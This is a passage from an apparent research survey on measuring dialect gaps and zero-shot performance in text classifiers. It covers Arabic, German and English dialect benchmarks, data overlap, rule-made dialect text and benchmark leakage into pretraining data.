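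Pooling datasets gives wide coverage quickly, but the differences between varieties then also reflect differences between datasets. The sentiment task covers nine Arabic varieties from eight separate datasets, including one about Saudi banks and one of Lebanese service reviews. The annotation schemes also differ, so Srivastava and Chiang had to reduce all the labels to positive and negative and drop the neutral texts before using the data. Faisal and colleagues say that a perfectly fair comparison would need parallel texts, which do not exist for most of these varieties.

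### Choosing varieties and checking them

Dialects have no agreed borders, and the datasets in DIALECTBENCH divide some languages by country, others by region or city, and a few by writing system. Faisal and colleagues grouped the varieties using the family tree in Glottolog, a database of the world's languages. As the baseline for each group, they chose the variety with the most data, usually the one with the most speakers. Multi-VALUE covers only varieties that speakers of standard American English can understand and leaves out creoles, while EnDive includes Jamaican English and describes colloquial Singaporean English as a creole. Average performance gaps from two such benchmarks are not comparable, even if both are described as tests of English dialects.

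Collectors of natural text seldom know how a writer speaks, so they use the writer's location instead. Srirag and colleagues took reviews only from towns and cities above a certain size and excluded tourist attractions, where many reviewers are visitors. Two of the researchers, native speakers of British and Indian English, guessed the variety of a sample of reviews. On the Indian reviews, their guesses matched the location 64% and 88% of the time. They agreed with each other not much more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.191). Australian and British reviews were especially hard to tell apart, so a gap in classifier accuracy between those two collections may be due to what people review and how they rate it rather than to dialect.

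Speakers of a dialect can check the texts directly, but the result depends on who they are. For Multi-VALUE, candidates took a short quiz in which they accepted or rejected example sentences, and a program compared their answers with published descriptions of the dialect they claimed to speak. The 72 people who judged about 19,000 sentence pairs included 29 speakers of Chicano English but only one each of Urban African American and Black South African English.

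The wording of the question put to speakers also matters. Three speakers from Atlanta judged each sentence for VALUE. The majority accepted every type of change at least 91% of the time, but all three agreed in only 58% to 85% of cases, depending on the feature. In early rounds, they disagreed more about what would sound awkward in their community than about grammar, so Ziems and colleagues split the question in two. Speakers also objected to the spelling "dey", which came from the linguistic literature, and some preferred "dey're". Linguists have mostly studied dialects through interviews, and their spellings don't always match how speakers write.

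A designer can also check whether the labels are still right by giving the dialect texts to speakers who haven't seen the originals, having them assign labels from scratch, and comparing the new labels with the old ones.

### Dialect texts that are nearly standard

Some sentences are the same in the dialect and the standard. In Multi-VALUE's question-answering test, the Chicano English rules changed only 1,726 of 7,983 questions, or 21.6%. A model scores the same on both versions of the unchanged questions, so if it loses ten points on the changed ones, its score on the whole test drops by about 2.2 points.

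To remove such texts from EnDive, Gupta and colleagues measured the overlap between each translation and its original with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared words and word sequences, and discarded every translation that scored 0.7 or above. In SST-2, the filter removed 19.3% of the Indian and 8.1% of the Jamaican translations. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, it removed 60.0% of the Indian and 0.4% of the Jamaican translations.

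The texts left after filtering form a challenge set, and the gap on them is larger than the gap on all the translations would be. If a model did equally well on both versions of the discarded Indian texts and lost ten points on the others, the gap over all of them would be four points. The filtered test measures how a model handles marked dialect, while the unfiltered test is closer to the texts a model would receive if speakers wrote the way GPT-4o translates. A benchmark should therefore publish the share of unchanged or nearly unchanged texts for each dialect.

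Designers don't always know that their dialect texts are nearly standard. SIB-200, a topic classification dataset in more than 200 languages and dialects, takes its texts from FLORES, a set of sentences translated into all those languages to test machine translation. The researcher Laurie Burchell noticed that the FLORES texts in Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni and Najdi Arabic, spoken mainly in Iraq, Yemen and Saudi Arabia, overlapped heavily with Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arabic countries share. The reason may be that people normally write news and encyclopedia sentences in the formal variety, unlike everyday messages.

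Srivastava and Chiang used SIB-200 for their Arabic topic test. They trained the classifier on 701 texts in Modern Standard Arabic and tested it on 204 texts in each variety. The unmodified Llama-2 had the following accuracy, in per cent:

| Variety | Accuracy | Reported overlap with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 77.5 | – |
| Mesopotamian | 76.5 | yes |
| Najdi | 76.5 | yes |
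| Ta'izzi-Adeni | 75.5 | yes |
| North Levantine | 75.5 | no |
| South Levantine | 73.0 | no |
| Tunisian | 72.5 | no |
| Moroccan | 67.6 | no |

Each text counts for about half a point, so the classifier got only two fewer texts right in Mesopotamian than in the standard. Its average accuracy over all seven dialects is 73.9%, 3.6 points below the standard. Without the three flagged varieties, the average is 72.2%, which widens the gap by almost half, to 5.3 points.

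Srivastava and Chiang published both averages for the unmodified model and for five versions with further training. Leaving out the three varieties lowered accuracy by one to two points for all six models but did not change their order. The overlap had therefore hidden part of the gap. It may also have made Arabic dialects look closer to the standard in the counts of pieces per word, since those come from parallel texts too.

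The scores alone would not have exposed the problem, because North Levantine, which nobody has flagged, scored as well as Ta'izzi-Adeni. The reliable check is to compare each dialect text with its standard version, which takes a few lines of code when the texts are parallel. Pooled benchmarks also need this check because they inherit the faults of their sources. DIALECTBENCH, for example, also takes its topic task from SIB-200.

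### When the dialect is the label

In dialect identification, the labels are the dialects, so withholding a dialect from training also withholds its label. The test then combines the difficulties of an unseen label and unfamiliar text. Sentences that belong to several dialects are a bigger problem here than in a topic test, because they have several correct dialect labels but the same topic in every dialect.

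*Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues, 2026) uses data from NADI, a series of competitions whose organisers labelled each tweet with one of 18 countries according to the user's estimated location. This gives the wrong label to tweets by users who have moved abroad, and many tweets would be natural in several countries. In a survey covering eight countries, speakers accepted one sentence, which means "Make sure to count me in with you", for all eight. When a sentence is equally likely to come from any of k countries but only one counts as correct, even a perfect classifier is right only 1/k of the time, or 12.5% for eight countries.

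Mekky and colleagues measured how often a tweet labeled with one country could also have come from another. They trained one classifier for each country, using its tweets as positive examples and dialect tweets from the other countries as negative ones. They tracked each classifier's confidence during training, then showed a sample of the tweets to one speaker from each of six countries and asked whether someone from that country could have written them. The Egyptian speaker accepted 51 of 60 "non-Egyptian" tweets that were hard for the classifier to reject. Even among tweets that the classifiers had consistently rejected, the six speakers accepted 12 of 60. So a fifth of the negative examples that seemed safe were wrong, though 60 tweets give only a rough estimate.

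Since 2024 the NADI test has allowed a sentence to have several country labels. The test set has 1,000 sentences, and speakers from 11 countries judged each one. Such labels are expensive (annotating 1,120 sentences with speakers from nine countries can cost $1,700), and the training tweets still have a single label each, so Mekky and colleagues generated labels for the training set automatically. They combined the answers of GPT-4o, which judged each sentence for all 18 countries, with those of classifiers trained on safer negative examples, namely strongly dialectal tweets from countries that aren't neighbours. A model trained on these labels had a macro F1 of 0.69 on the test, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier system.

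A sentence can also be correct in two closely related languages. For *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected such sentences for pairs of languages. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), for example, is both Czech and Slovak. They looked for sentences made up of words common in both languages, ranked them by how probable they were in each, and had native speakers or advanced students check the top 1,200 per pair. They then tested four widely used language identifiers, which always give exactly one answer. OpenLID labeled 91% of the Czech-Slovak sentences Czech, and GlotLID labeled 97% of the Portuguese-Galician ones Portuguese.

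The bias usually favours the language with more data, although the identifier FastText returned Slovak 62% of the time. This matters when collecting natural posts, because collectors often use such programs to filter text by language. Srirag and colleagues, for example, kept only reviews that FastText classified as English. Such a filter may discard the reviews with the most local words and make the dialect look more standard than it is.

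The German task at VarDial 2018, a workshop on similar languages and dialects, was an early attempt to withhold a whole dialect from training. Participants received transcribed speech from Basel, Bern, Lucerne and Zurich. The organisers then added a "surprise dialect" to the test data and offered two tracks, one with the four known dialects and one with all five.

Eight teams took part. Three used support vector machines, a standard method before large language models, and others tried neural networks, naive Bayes and a voting ensemble. Ciobanu, Malmasi and Dinu (2018), in *German Dialect Identification Using Classifier Ensembles*, came third with an F1 of 62.03%. Their system was trained to identify the four known dialects, so it could not name the fifth. The score shows that the four were hard to separate even with training data for each.

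*Language Model Adaptation for Language and Dialect Identification of Text* (Jauhiainen, Lindén and Jauhiainen, 2019) describes the winning system, built by a team from Helsinki, which learned from the unlabelled test sentences. The system compared each sentence with statistics on words and letter sequences in each dialect. As it worked through the test, it used a confidence score to guide which sentences it added to the statistics of the dialect it had assigned them to. This helps when the test speakers differ from the training speakers, but the method assumes that every text is in a dialect the system already knows. If the system confidently labelled a sentence in the surprise dialect as Bern or Zurich, it would add the sentence to that dialect's statistics, making the next mistake more likely.

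## What tests on unseen dialects have found

Researchers measure a dialect gap by training a model on the standard variety and testing it on both the standard variety and the dialect. They have to choose every setting without looking at dialect results. Srivastava and Chiang, for example, stopped each training run after 2,500 steps, when the training loss had levelled off, instead of picking the version that did best on the dialect tests.

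### Paired and unpaired texts

Srivastava and Chiang measured dialect gaps on two Arabic tasks with the language model Llama-2-7B. Their topic test has the same 204 texts in every variety. Their sentiment test takes the texts for each dialect from separate datasets, so the standard and dialect texts share only the two labels, positive and negative. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

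| Variety | Topic, paired texts | Gap | Sentiment, unpaired texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 77.5 | – | 81.7 | – |
| Tunisian | 72.5 | 5.0 | 53.9 | 27.8 |
| Moroccan | 67.6 | 9.9 | 60.9 | 20.8 |
| Average of all tested dialects | 73.9 | 3.6 | 54.5 | 27.2 |

The near-standard texts in SIB-200 make the topic average somewhat too small, but correcting for them adds less than two points. Sentiment may depend more on dialect words than topic does, but the unpaired test can't establish this because its texts also differ in subject, length and label mix. One of the Tunisian sources is also in Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters). The two tests differ on which dialect is harder.

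The Algerian sentiment score of 41.1%, worse than tossing a coin, shows how much the label mix can matter. Suppose 70% of a dialect's texts are positive, and a classifier labels 30% of texts positive regardless of their content. Its accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. On another collection, with 30% positive texts, the same classifier would score 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Paired texts have the same label mix on both sides, so the mix cannot create a gap by itself.

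Pairing also makes the gap more precise. Let b be the number of texts that the classifier gets right only in the standard, c the number it gets right only in the dialect, and n the number of pairs. The gap and its standard error are

gap = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the topic test, the classifier got 158 of the 204 texts right in standard Arabic and 148 right in Tunisian, a gap of 4.9 points. If it got 16 texts right only in the standard and 6 right only in Tunisian, the 95% interval for that gap is about ±4.5 points. If the two scores had come from unrelated sets of 204 texts, the interval would be about ±8.4 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Readers can't work out those two counts from the scores alone, so a benchmark should publish the predictions for each text.

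### Sentiment and sarcasm in three countries

Paired texts are usually translations, so researchers who want to test on what people really write have to use unpaired texts. In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and the United Kingdom, and had native speakers label them for sentiment and sarcasm. They then fine-tuned nine models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

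In the main results, each model was trained and tested on the same variety, so these are not scores on unseen dialects. They show that scores on unpaired collections can differ widely even when the variety is in the training data. On sentiment in Google reviews, the nine models had an average macro F1 of 0.94 for Australia, 0.86 for the United Kingdom and 0.64 for India. The gap between Australia and India was much smaller in a preliminary test with star ratings as labels, where a single small model scored 0.79 on the Australian reviews and 0.76 on the Indian ones.

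Sarcasm results look more even, but the share of Reddit comments that are sarcastic varies widely from dialect to dialect. A classifier that always answers "not sarcastic" has a macro F1 of (1 − p) / (2 − p), where p is the share of sarcastic comments.

| Variety | Sarcastic comments | Macro F1 of always answering "not sarcastic" | Average macro F1 of the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 42% | 0.37 | 0.62 |
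| British | 22% | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Indian | 13% | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The score on Indian comments is only 6 points below the score on Australian ones. But the models beat always giving the same answer by 25 points on Australian comments and by only about 10 on Indian ones. The comments also differ in subject, since the Indian ones come partly from a Bollywood gossip forum and the Australian ones partly from a forum on national politics.

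Srirag and colleagues also searched the errors of their best model, Mistral, for dialect features such as missing articles and dropped pronouns. They found 97 features in 90 misclassified Indian texts, compared with 9 in 70 Australian texts and 7 in 53 British ones. This is consistent with dialect causing errors, but they did not count the features in correctly classified texts, so Indian texts may simply contain more of them in general.

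### One dialect, several gaps

In *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, Blaschke, Winkler and Plank compared in several ways how well models sort German and Bavarian requests to a voice assistant into ten intents. They trained every model on about 2,500 standard German requests from the MASSIVE dataset, then tested it on 361 other MASSIVE requests and 412 requests from the xSID dataset, each in both German and Bavarian.

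They also recorded the person who had translated xSID into Bavarian, a native speaker of both varieties, reading it aloud in each. The two sets of recordings have the same speaker, content and recording conditions, and differ only in variety. Some models took text as input, some took audio, and some took a speech recogniser's transcripts of the recordings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

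| Input | Test set | German | Bavarian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, average of four models | MASSIVE | 93.1 | 59.7 | 33.4 |
| Text, average of four models | xSID | 81.8 | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| Automatic transcripts, average | xSID | 77.1 | 52.5 | 24.6 |
| Sound, average of nine models | xSID | 70.6 | 60.8 | 9.8 |
| Sound, Whisper large-v3 | xSID | 82.7 | 72.5 | 10.2 |
| Sound, mHuBERT | xSID | 59.7 | 53.6 | 6.1 |

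The text models score 33.4 points lower on Bavarian than on German in MASSIVE, and 23.0 points lower in xSID. Their Bavarian scores are almost the same on both test sets, so the difference comes from German. The training data also comes from MASSIVE, which makes its German requests easy for the models, while xSID is new to them even in German. A test set that is unfamiliar for reasons other than dialect can therefore make the dialect gap look smaller.

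mHuBERT had the smallest gap but is a poor choice for Bavarian speakers. It recognised 53.6% of their requests, while Whisper large-v3, a speech model from OpenAI, recognised 72.5% despite a larger gap.

Speech models handled Bavarian better than text models did, although text models were generally better on German. Blaschke and colleagues suggest this is because speech models process a continuous signal rather than word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which unfamiliar spellings can disrupt. Transcription can also help, since Whisper tends to write dialect down as standard German. In a test using recordings in eight Swiss German dialects and ten news-like topics, text models averaged 43.7% on the written dialect, 52.7% on transcripts from Whisper large-v3 and 54.0% on the standard German text, so the transcripts removed most of the gap. With transcripts from weaker recognisers, the text models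 did worse than on the written dialect. The Bavarian recordings all come from one speaker reading aloud, so results could differ for spontaneous requests from many speakers.

### Training on one dialect and testing on another

Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *DIA-HARM*, tested 16 detectors that classify a text as disinformation or genuine. They rewrote the texts of nine English datasets in 50 dialects using the grammar rules of Multi-VALUE, which gave 194,960 texts after filtering. Ten of the detectors were trained for the task, and six were language models prompted without labelled examples.

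Nine of the ten detectors trained only on standard English lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points of macro F1 on dialect versions of human-written texts. The tenth, CT-BERT, gained 11.4 points. There is no obvious reason a grammatical rewrite would make disinformation easier to spot. Lucas and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the tweets used to pretrain CT-BERT and the news articles in the test, which would have made its score on standard English unusually low. On AI-written texts, the trained detectors' scores stayed stable or improved.

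They then trained five detectors on one dialect at a time and tested each on the other 49, which gives 2,450 pairs of training and test dialects.

| Detector | Average macro F1 over all pairs | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| TextCNN | 92.8 | 95.1 |
| BiGRU | 91.4 | 95.1 |
| dEFEND | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| XLM-R | 39.8 | 80.3 |

The choice of training dialect affected scores more than the choice of test dialect. Averages ranged from 74.2 for detectors trained on Scottish English to 92.5 for those trained on Ghanaian English. By test dialect, they ranged only from 80.0 for Maltese English to 85.3 for Scottish English. These figures are hard to interpret because XLM-R's failure lowers the scores of all the dialects by about ten points. The five detectors average 81.9, while the four without XLM-R average 92.4. If XLM-R's training happened to collapse on some dialects and not on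 others, that could also determine which dialects look like bad training data.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that multilingual models transfer well between dialects and recommend them. But XLM-R, which is also multilingual, did worst by far. mDeBERTa's success may have more to do with that particular model than with the number of languages in its pretraining.

An F1 score also doesn't show whether errors are false alarms or misses. The rewriting caused 31,189 errors, of which 27,020 were false alarms (genuine texts labelled as disinformation) and 4,169 were misses. Twitter posts made up a third of the test data but 71.7% of the false alarms. The main effect on dialect speakers would be that platforms flag their truthful posts. The kind of error depended on the training data, however. Detectors trained only on standard English missed more human-written disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects.

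Srirag and colleagues found that transfer between the three varieties in *BESSTIE* depends on the task. When they fine-tuned Mistral to classify sentiment in one country's texts, it did about as well on texts from the other two countries. Fine-tuning it to detect sarcasm in one country's texts improved its score there but clearly lowered it elsewhere. Sarcasm often relies on knowledge of local politics and culture, so a test like *DIA-HARM*, which alters texts using grammar rules, would not detect this kind of failure.

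### What an average over dialects hides

Srivastava and Chiang wanted to reduce the gap without dialect data. They continued pretraining four versions of Llama-2-7B on ordinary web text in German, Italian and Arabic, altering the text in a different way for each version. One method inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped single characters, so that "heute" might become "helte". The others split words into different pieces, replaced 5% of the pieces at random, or imitated regular sound changes between related varieties. As a control, they trained a fifth version on the unaltered text. They then trained small classifiers on standard texts only.

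Across nine combinations of language and task, some of which label single words instead of whole texts, dialect scores rose by 3.0 points on average and standard scores by 0.8. The 3.0-point average includes the control, which used unaltered text. Calculated from the published averages, the dialect gain was 2.8 points for the control and 3.0 for the four kinds of altered text, so most of it came from additional training on text in the three languages. Only character noise gave a clearly larger gain, at 4.3 points. On German intent classification, it raised average dialect accuracy from 61.1% to 71.2%, compared with 65.4% for unaltered text.

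The German average conceals large differences between the dialects. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Variety | No further training | Unaltered text | Character noise | Gain from character noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard German | 94.2 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 1.3 |
| Bavarian | 62.8 | 71.7 | 77.8 | 15.0 |
| South Tyrolean | 67.6 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 8.2 |
| Swiss German | 53.0 | 51.9 | 60.0 | 7.0 |
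| Average of the three dialects | 61.1 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 10.1 |

Swiss German started with the lowest score and gained the least. Unaltered text raised the average by 4.3 points but did not help Swiss German. With character noise, the difference between the best and worst dialects grew from 14.6 to 17.8 points, and four in ten requests from a Swiss customer would still be misunderstood. The same thing happens in the Arabic topic test, where the average gap is 3.6 points and the Moroccan gap is 9.9.

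Character noise corrected some of the original model's errors. For example, the original model classified "stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah", South Tyrolean for setting an alarm at ten in the morning, as a restaurant booking, but the model with character noise classified it correctly. In a smaller experiment with another model, Qwen2-7B, character noise raised the German dialect average by a similar amount, from 61.9% to 70.3%.

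Benchmarks should therefore report the score for every dialect and identify the lowest, though the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If seven dialects were equally hard and each had its own 204 test texts, with an accuracy of about 74%, the lowest score would on average be about 4 points below the mean by chance. Testing on versions of the same texts in every dialect reduces this effect because a hard text is usually hard in all of them.

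### Prompted language models

Large language models can classify without task training, and their dialect gaps vary even more. Gupta and colleagues tested DeepSeek-v3 on the translated texts in *EnDive*. On SST-2, the sentiment set, it scored 91.9% in African American English and 90.0% in standard English, and it was never more than 0.3 points below its standard English score in any of the five dialects. On WSC, where the model must decide what a pronoun refers to, it scored 54.8% in African American English and 81.7% in standard English. Part of that gap may come from the translations, because rewriting a sentence can remove the clue that shows what the pronoun refers to.

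In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller models on a broader set of tasks. They found clear gaps between the models' scores on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks that includes SST-2, and on VALUE, its rule-made African American English version. The researchers then trained the models further on a corpus of 18 varieties of English, followed by general instruction data, and tested them again.

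| Model | GLUE, before | VALUE, before | Gap, before | GLUE, after | VALUE, after | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 12.3 | 64.0 | 65.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 9.7 | 49.3 | 43.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 | 50.8 | 43.7 | 7.1 |

The gap shrank for all three models, but only Qwen became much better at the dialect. Llama's gap narrowed mainly because its score on standard English fell by 3.6 points, and Gemma became worse at both standard English and the dialect. Scores also depended on the task. On the *BESSTIE* texts, the three original models scored between 85 and 87 on sentiment and between 34 and 38 on sarcasm.

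The prompted models in *DIA-HARM* did badly. The best, Mistral-7B, had a macro F1 of 78.3 on the dialect texts, while the trained detectors scored 94 to 97 on human-written dialect texts. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.2. A model that gave the same answer every time would score about 33 on a balanced test, so Llama-3.2-1B hardly ever gave a usable answer. Lucas and colleagues report that some models abstained on up to 98% of the texts. Llama-3.2-1B's dialect gap was only 1.9 points because it had also failed on standard English. For another model, Llama-3.2-3B, adding a few labelled examples in standard English to the prompt reduced the gap from 63.0 to 18.8 points, but the same examples rewritten in the test dialect reduced it only to 57.3.

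Whether prompted models beat fine-tuned ones can depend on the fine-tuned models' training data. In *Testing the Boundaries of LLMs*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2025) compared GPT-4, given three examples per prompt, with fine-tuned encoders. On Arabic sentiment, where the encoders had trained on pooled data that included the dialects, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 69.1% and the best encoder 80.1%. On topic classification in 38 varieties of many languages, where the encoders had trained only on English or on the main variety of each language group, GPT-4 had an F1 of 84.9 and the best encoder 75.3. The label sets also differed, and the prompted models fell furthest behind the encoders on Egyptian and Tunisian Arabic, whose label sets also included "neutral".

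These classification results come from models that are now at least a year old, and the evidence on newer models comes from other tasks. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared standard and African American English versions of about 300 problems in mathematics, logic, algorithms and planning. Every model family did worse on the dialect versions, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a second experiment, Yang made nine smaller models process the text one character at a time, so that dialect spellings could no longer cause words to be split into unusual pieces. The accuracy gap widened for five models and narrowed for four. How models split words therefore cannot fully explain the gap, at least for English, where dialect spelling differs less from the standard than it does in German.

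### Whether rule-made text overstates the gap

The gaps in *DIA-HARM* and VALUE come from text that a program generated using grammar rules, so their size on natural writing is uncertain. Lucas and colleagues call their results a lower bound, arguing that a detector that fails when only the grammar changes will fail more often when vocabulary and style change too.

The rules leave out much of what makes a dialect hard. Yang used an embedding model to measure the cosine similarity between standard and dialect versions of the same text. Rule-made versions in five dialects all scored above 0.98, whereas real African American English tweets and their standard rewrites scored 0.92. The tweets are shorter and more casual than the passages the rules were applied to, which could explain some of the difference. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) adds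 that speakers of different dialects may differ in their typing errors and capitalisation, which the rules ignore.

Rules that rewrite text into a dialect can put more dialect features into a sentence than a speaker would use. The Indian English performance gap that Ziems and colleagues measured shrank by almost a quarter once speakers had corrected the questions. Some rules also damage the meaning. One of the sample rewrites in *DIA-HARM* turns "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are", and a detector's error on that text is not necessarily a failure on a real dialect. In *DialectLLM*, which tests whether language models can identify and write dialects, all the models did worse on the part with the most extreme grammatical changes.

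The effect measured on rule-made text is not necessarily a lower bound, because such text probably overstates the effect of grammar and leaves out the effects of spelling and vocabulary. Which error is larger depends on the dialect. For written Bavarian and Swiss German, where spelling is the most obvious difference from the standard, grammar rules would miss most of the problem. For Indian English, whose speakers mostly use standard spelling, the rules may exaggerate it. Speakers' corrections to a few hundred texts would show which error is larger for a given dialect and task, as they did for Ziems and colleagues. A full check against text that people originally wrote in the dialect is not yet possible for disinformation, because Lucas and colleagues know of no such dataset of false claims in a non-standard dialect of English.

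## When withheld material was seen after all

A held-out split controls only the training that the designer runs, so withheld material can still reach the model by another route before the test. This is called leakage. Srivastava and Chiang kept dialect texts out of the training data for their German intent classifier, but they did not choose the web text from which Llama-2 had learned German.

In an early case from image classification, researchers tested whether a classifier could recognise animals missing from its training data. But they first passed every photograph through a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has labelled photographs of most of those "unseen" animals. *Zero-Shot Learning* replaced the split with one that avoids the overlap. The score of a method called SAE fell from 80.6% to 53.0%, and from first place among 13 methods to ninth. The new test animals may also be harder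 to recognise, but on bird photographs, where there had been little overlap, SAE's score barely changed, from 33.4% to 33.3%.

### How withheld material reaches a model

Much pretraining text comes from the web, and so do many benchmarks. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool that searches web-scale text collections for exact strings, found four causes of overlap between the two. Benchmark designers take items from websites; online quizzes and other benchmarks reuse items; blogs and papers quote them as examples; and some items match online text by coincidence. The first cause can affect datasets of Amazon reviews or Yahoo questions, because the originals may still be online beside their star rating or category.

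All 22 datasets in BTZSC are public, so some may appear in the models' pretraining text, which developers often document only in part. Aarab checked the models' documentation, but that check cannot rule out overlap. MTEB has the same limitation.

Dialects also get into pretraining text, in small amounts. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic classifier over 12 open text collections to find African American Language (their term for African American English). It flagged between 0.0009% and 0.18% of the documents in each collection. The highest share, in a collection of 20.8 billion documents, amounts to about 37 million. Many of these are probably false positives. When native speakers checked flagged texts from another collection, they found features of the dialect in only 44.7% of those the classifier had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in 23.0% of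 those above 0.9. Many were lists of search terms or artists' names.

Counting dialect words can also mislead, because some have a different meaning in the standard variety. *DialectGen* (2025), a benchmark for generating images from dialect prompts, checked such words in two large training collections. The Chicano and Indian English words occurred there, but never in their dialect sense.

Fine-tuning on related tasks can also expose a model to withheld labels. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity*, studied models that find mentions of given types, such as "person" or "medicine", in a text. Developers now train these models on automatically generated data with thousands of types, and some of these training sets contained more than 80% of the types in the supposedly zero-shot tests. The models generally scored higher on types that had occurred in training than on those that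 had not.

Golde and colleagues propose a measure of how familiar a test label is. An embedding model compares it with the label of every training example, and the program ranks the 1,000 most similar examples. With s_k as the cosine similarity of the example at rank k, and negative values set to 0,

Familiarity = Σ (s_k / k) / Σ (1 / k)

Familiarity is 1 if the exact label has at least 1,000 training examples. Across five training sets, average familiarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.90. The same model architecture reached an average F1 of 0.29 with the training set that had the lowest familiarity and 0.59 with the one that had the highest. The training sets also differ in quality, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference in F1.

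Developers can also tune a model towards a public score without putting any test item into its training data. Beskorovainyi's Cyrillic label spellings, added to raise a jargon score, are a mild example. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of coding agents for this on 89 familiar tasks with slightly altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. Some alterations may have made the tasks harder, so tuning does not necessarily explain the whole drop.

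### A fault in the splitting code

Leakage can also come from the designer's own program. When Beskorovainyi first compared the two releases of Ru-Jev, the newer one seemed much worse at judging whether Russian sentences are grammatically acceptable. On the new validation set, the older release scored 0.909 and the newer one 0.647.

The program that prepared the data shuffled the rows of this task and set aside the first 10% for validation. It made every random choice from a single stream of random numbers with a fixed seed. For the newer release, Beskorovainyi added alternative label wordings to some tasks, and choosing among them used up extra random numbers. Each later task therefore began at a different point in the stream and got a different split, although its texts and the seed had not changed.

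The rows were reshuffled regardless of which set they had been in before. Since 90% of them had been in the old training set, about 90% of the new validation rows should have come from it. The share was 90.3% for acceptability and 89.4% for a reasoning task, but 47.2% for review ratings and 21.6% for toxicity. The last two were probably lower because the program takes at most 30,000 rows from larger collections, so many of the new validation rows had been in neither old set.

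The older release had therefore scored 0.909 mostly on its own training data. On rows it had not trained on, it scored 0.650, almost the same as the newer release's 0.647, so the split caused the drop. On six tasks whose rows and label wordings were identical in both versions of the data, each release answered 8,120 of 10,157 questions correctly. Beskorovainyi now gives each task its own random stream, seeded from the task's name, so changing one task cannot move the rows of another.

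Even the corrected acceptability scores are unreliable. The dataset's publishers keep its test labels secret and mark them −1, which the program treated as "unacceptable". Both releases trained on about 2,500 of these test sentences, almost all with this invented label. When rows with the invented label are left out of the validation set, the newer release scores 0.689, below the 0.737 that always giving the more common answer would score. The program also added the public test sets for review sentiment, review ratings and toxicity, with their real labels, to the pool from which it drew training data. Anyone who tests Ru-Jev on those sets would be testing it on training data.

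### What "unseen" can still mean

The fully unseen setting of Yin and colleagues rules out labelled examples for the task but allows any unlabelled text. A model pretrained on much of the web has been trained on text about songs, playlists and loudspeakers, probably including the phrase "play music". The label is unseen only in the sense that the model received no labelled music requests for this assistant, which is a much weaker condition than having no exposure to the concept.

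The weaker condition is often enough, because a company that adds "play music" to its assistant wants the model to use what it knows about music. That knowledge helps customers as much as it helps the test score. Memorised test items raise the score without helping the model handle new messages from customers. A designer who reports a zero-shot score should therefore specify whether the test items, the label names or only the labelled examples were absent from training. With a prompted model whose pretraining text is secret, the designer can usually vouch only for the examples supplied in the test itself.

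Dialects raise the same issue. A model's pretraining data may include some Bavarian and almost no South Tyrolean, so one dialect can be much less familiar than the other even if the classifier's training data contains neither.

### Measuring exposure

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which are language models that have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and a new question, then continued writing after its answer. A different test item, whose text was not in the prompt, counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options and the reference answer exactly, ignoring letter case and spacing.

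The table gives the share of leaked items in three of the 20 benchmarks: HumanEval (programming), OpenBookQA (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The last two columns give the average score over all 20 benchmarks, before and after the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items wrong |
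|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 85.17 | 68.55 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. It is harsh, because a model may be able to solve an item that it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.66, which surely understates its programming ability. But exact matching misses paraphrased copies, so a low share of matches does not prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated. None of the 20 benchmarks is a topic, intent or sentiment dataset.

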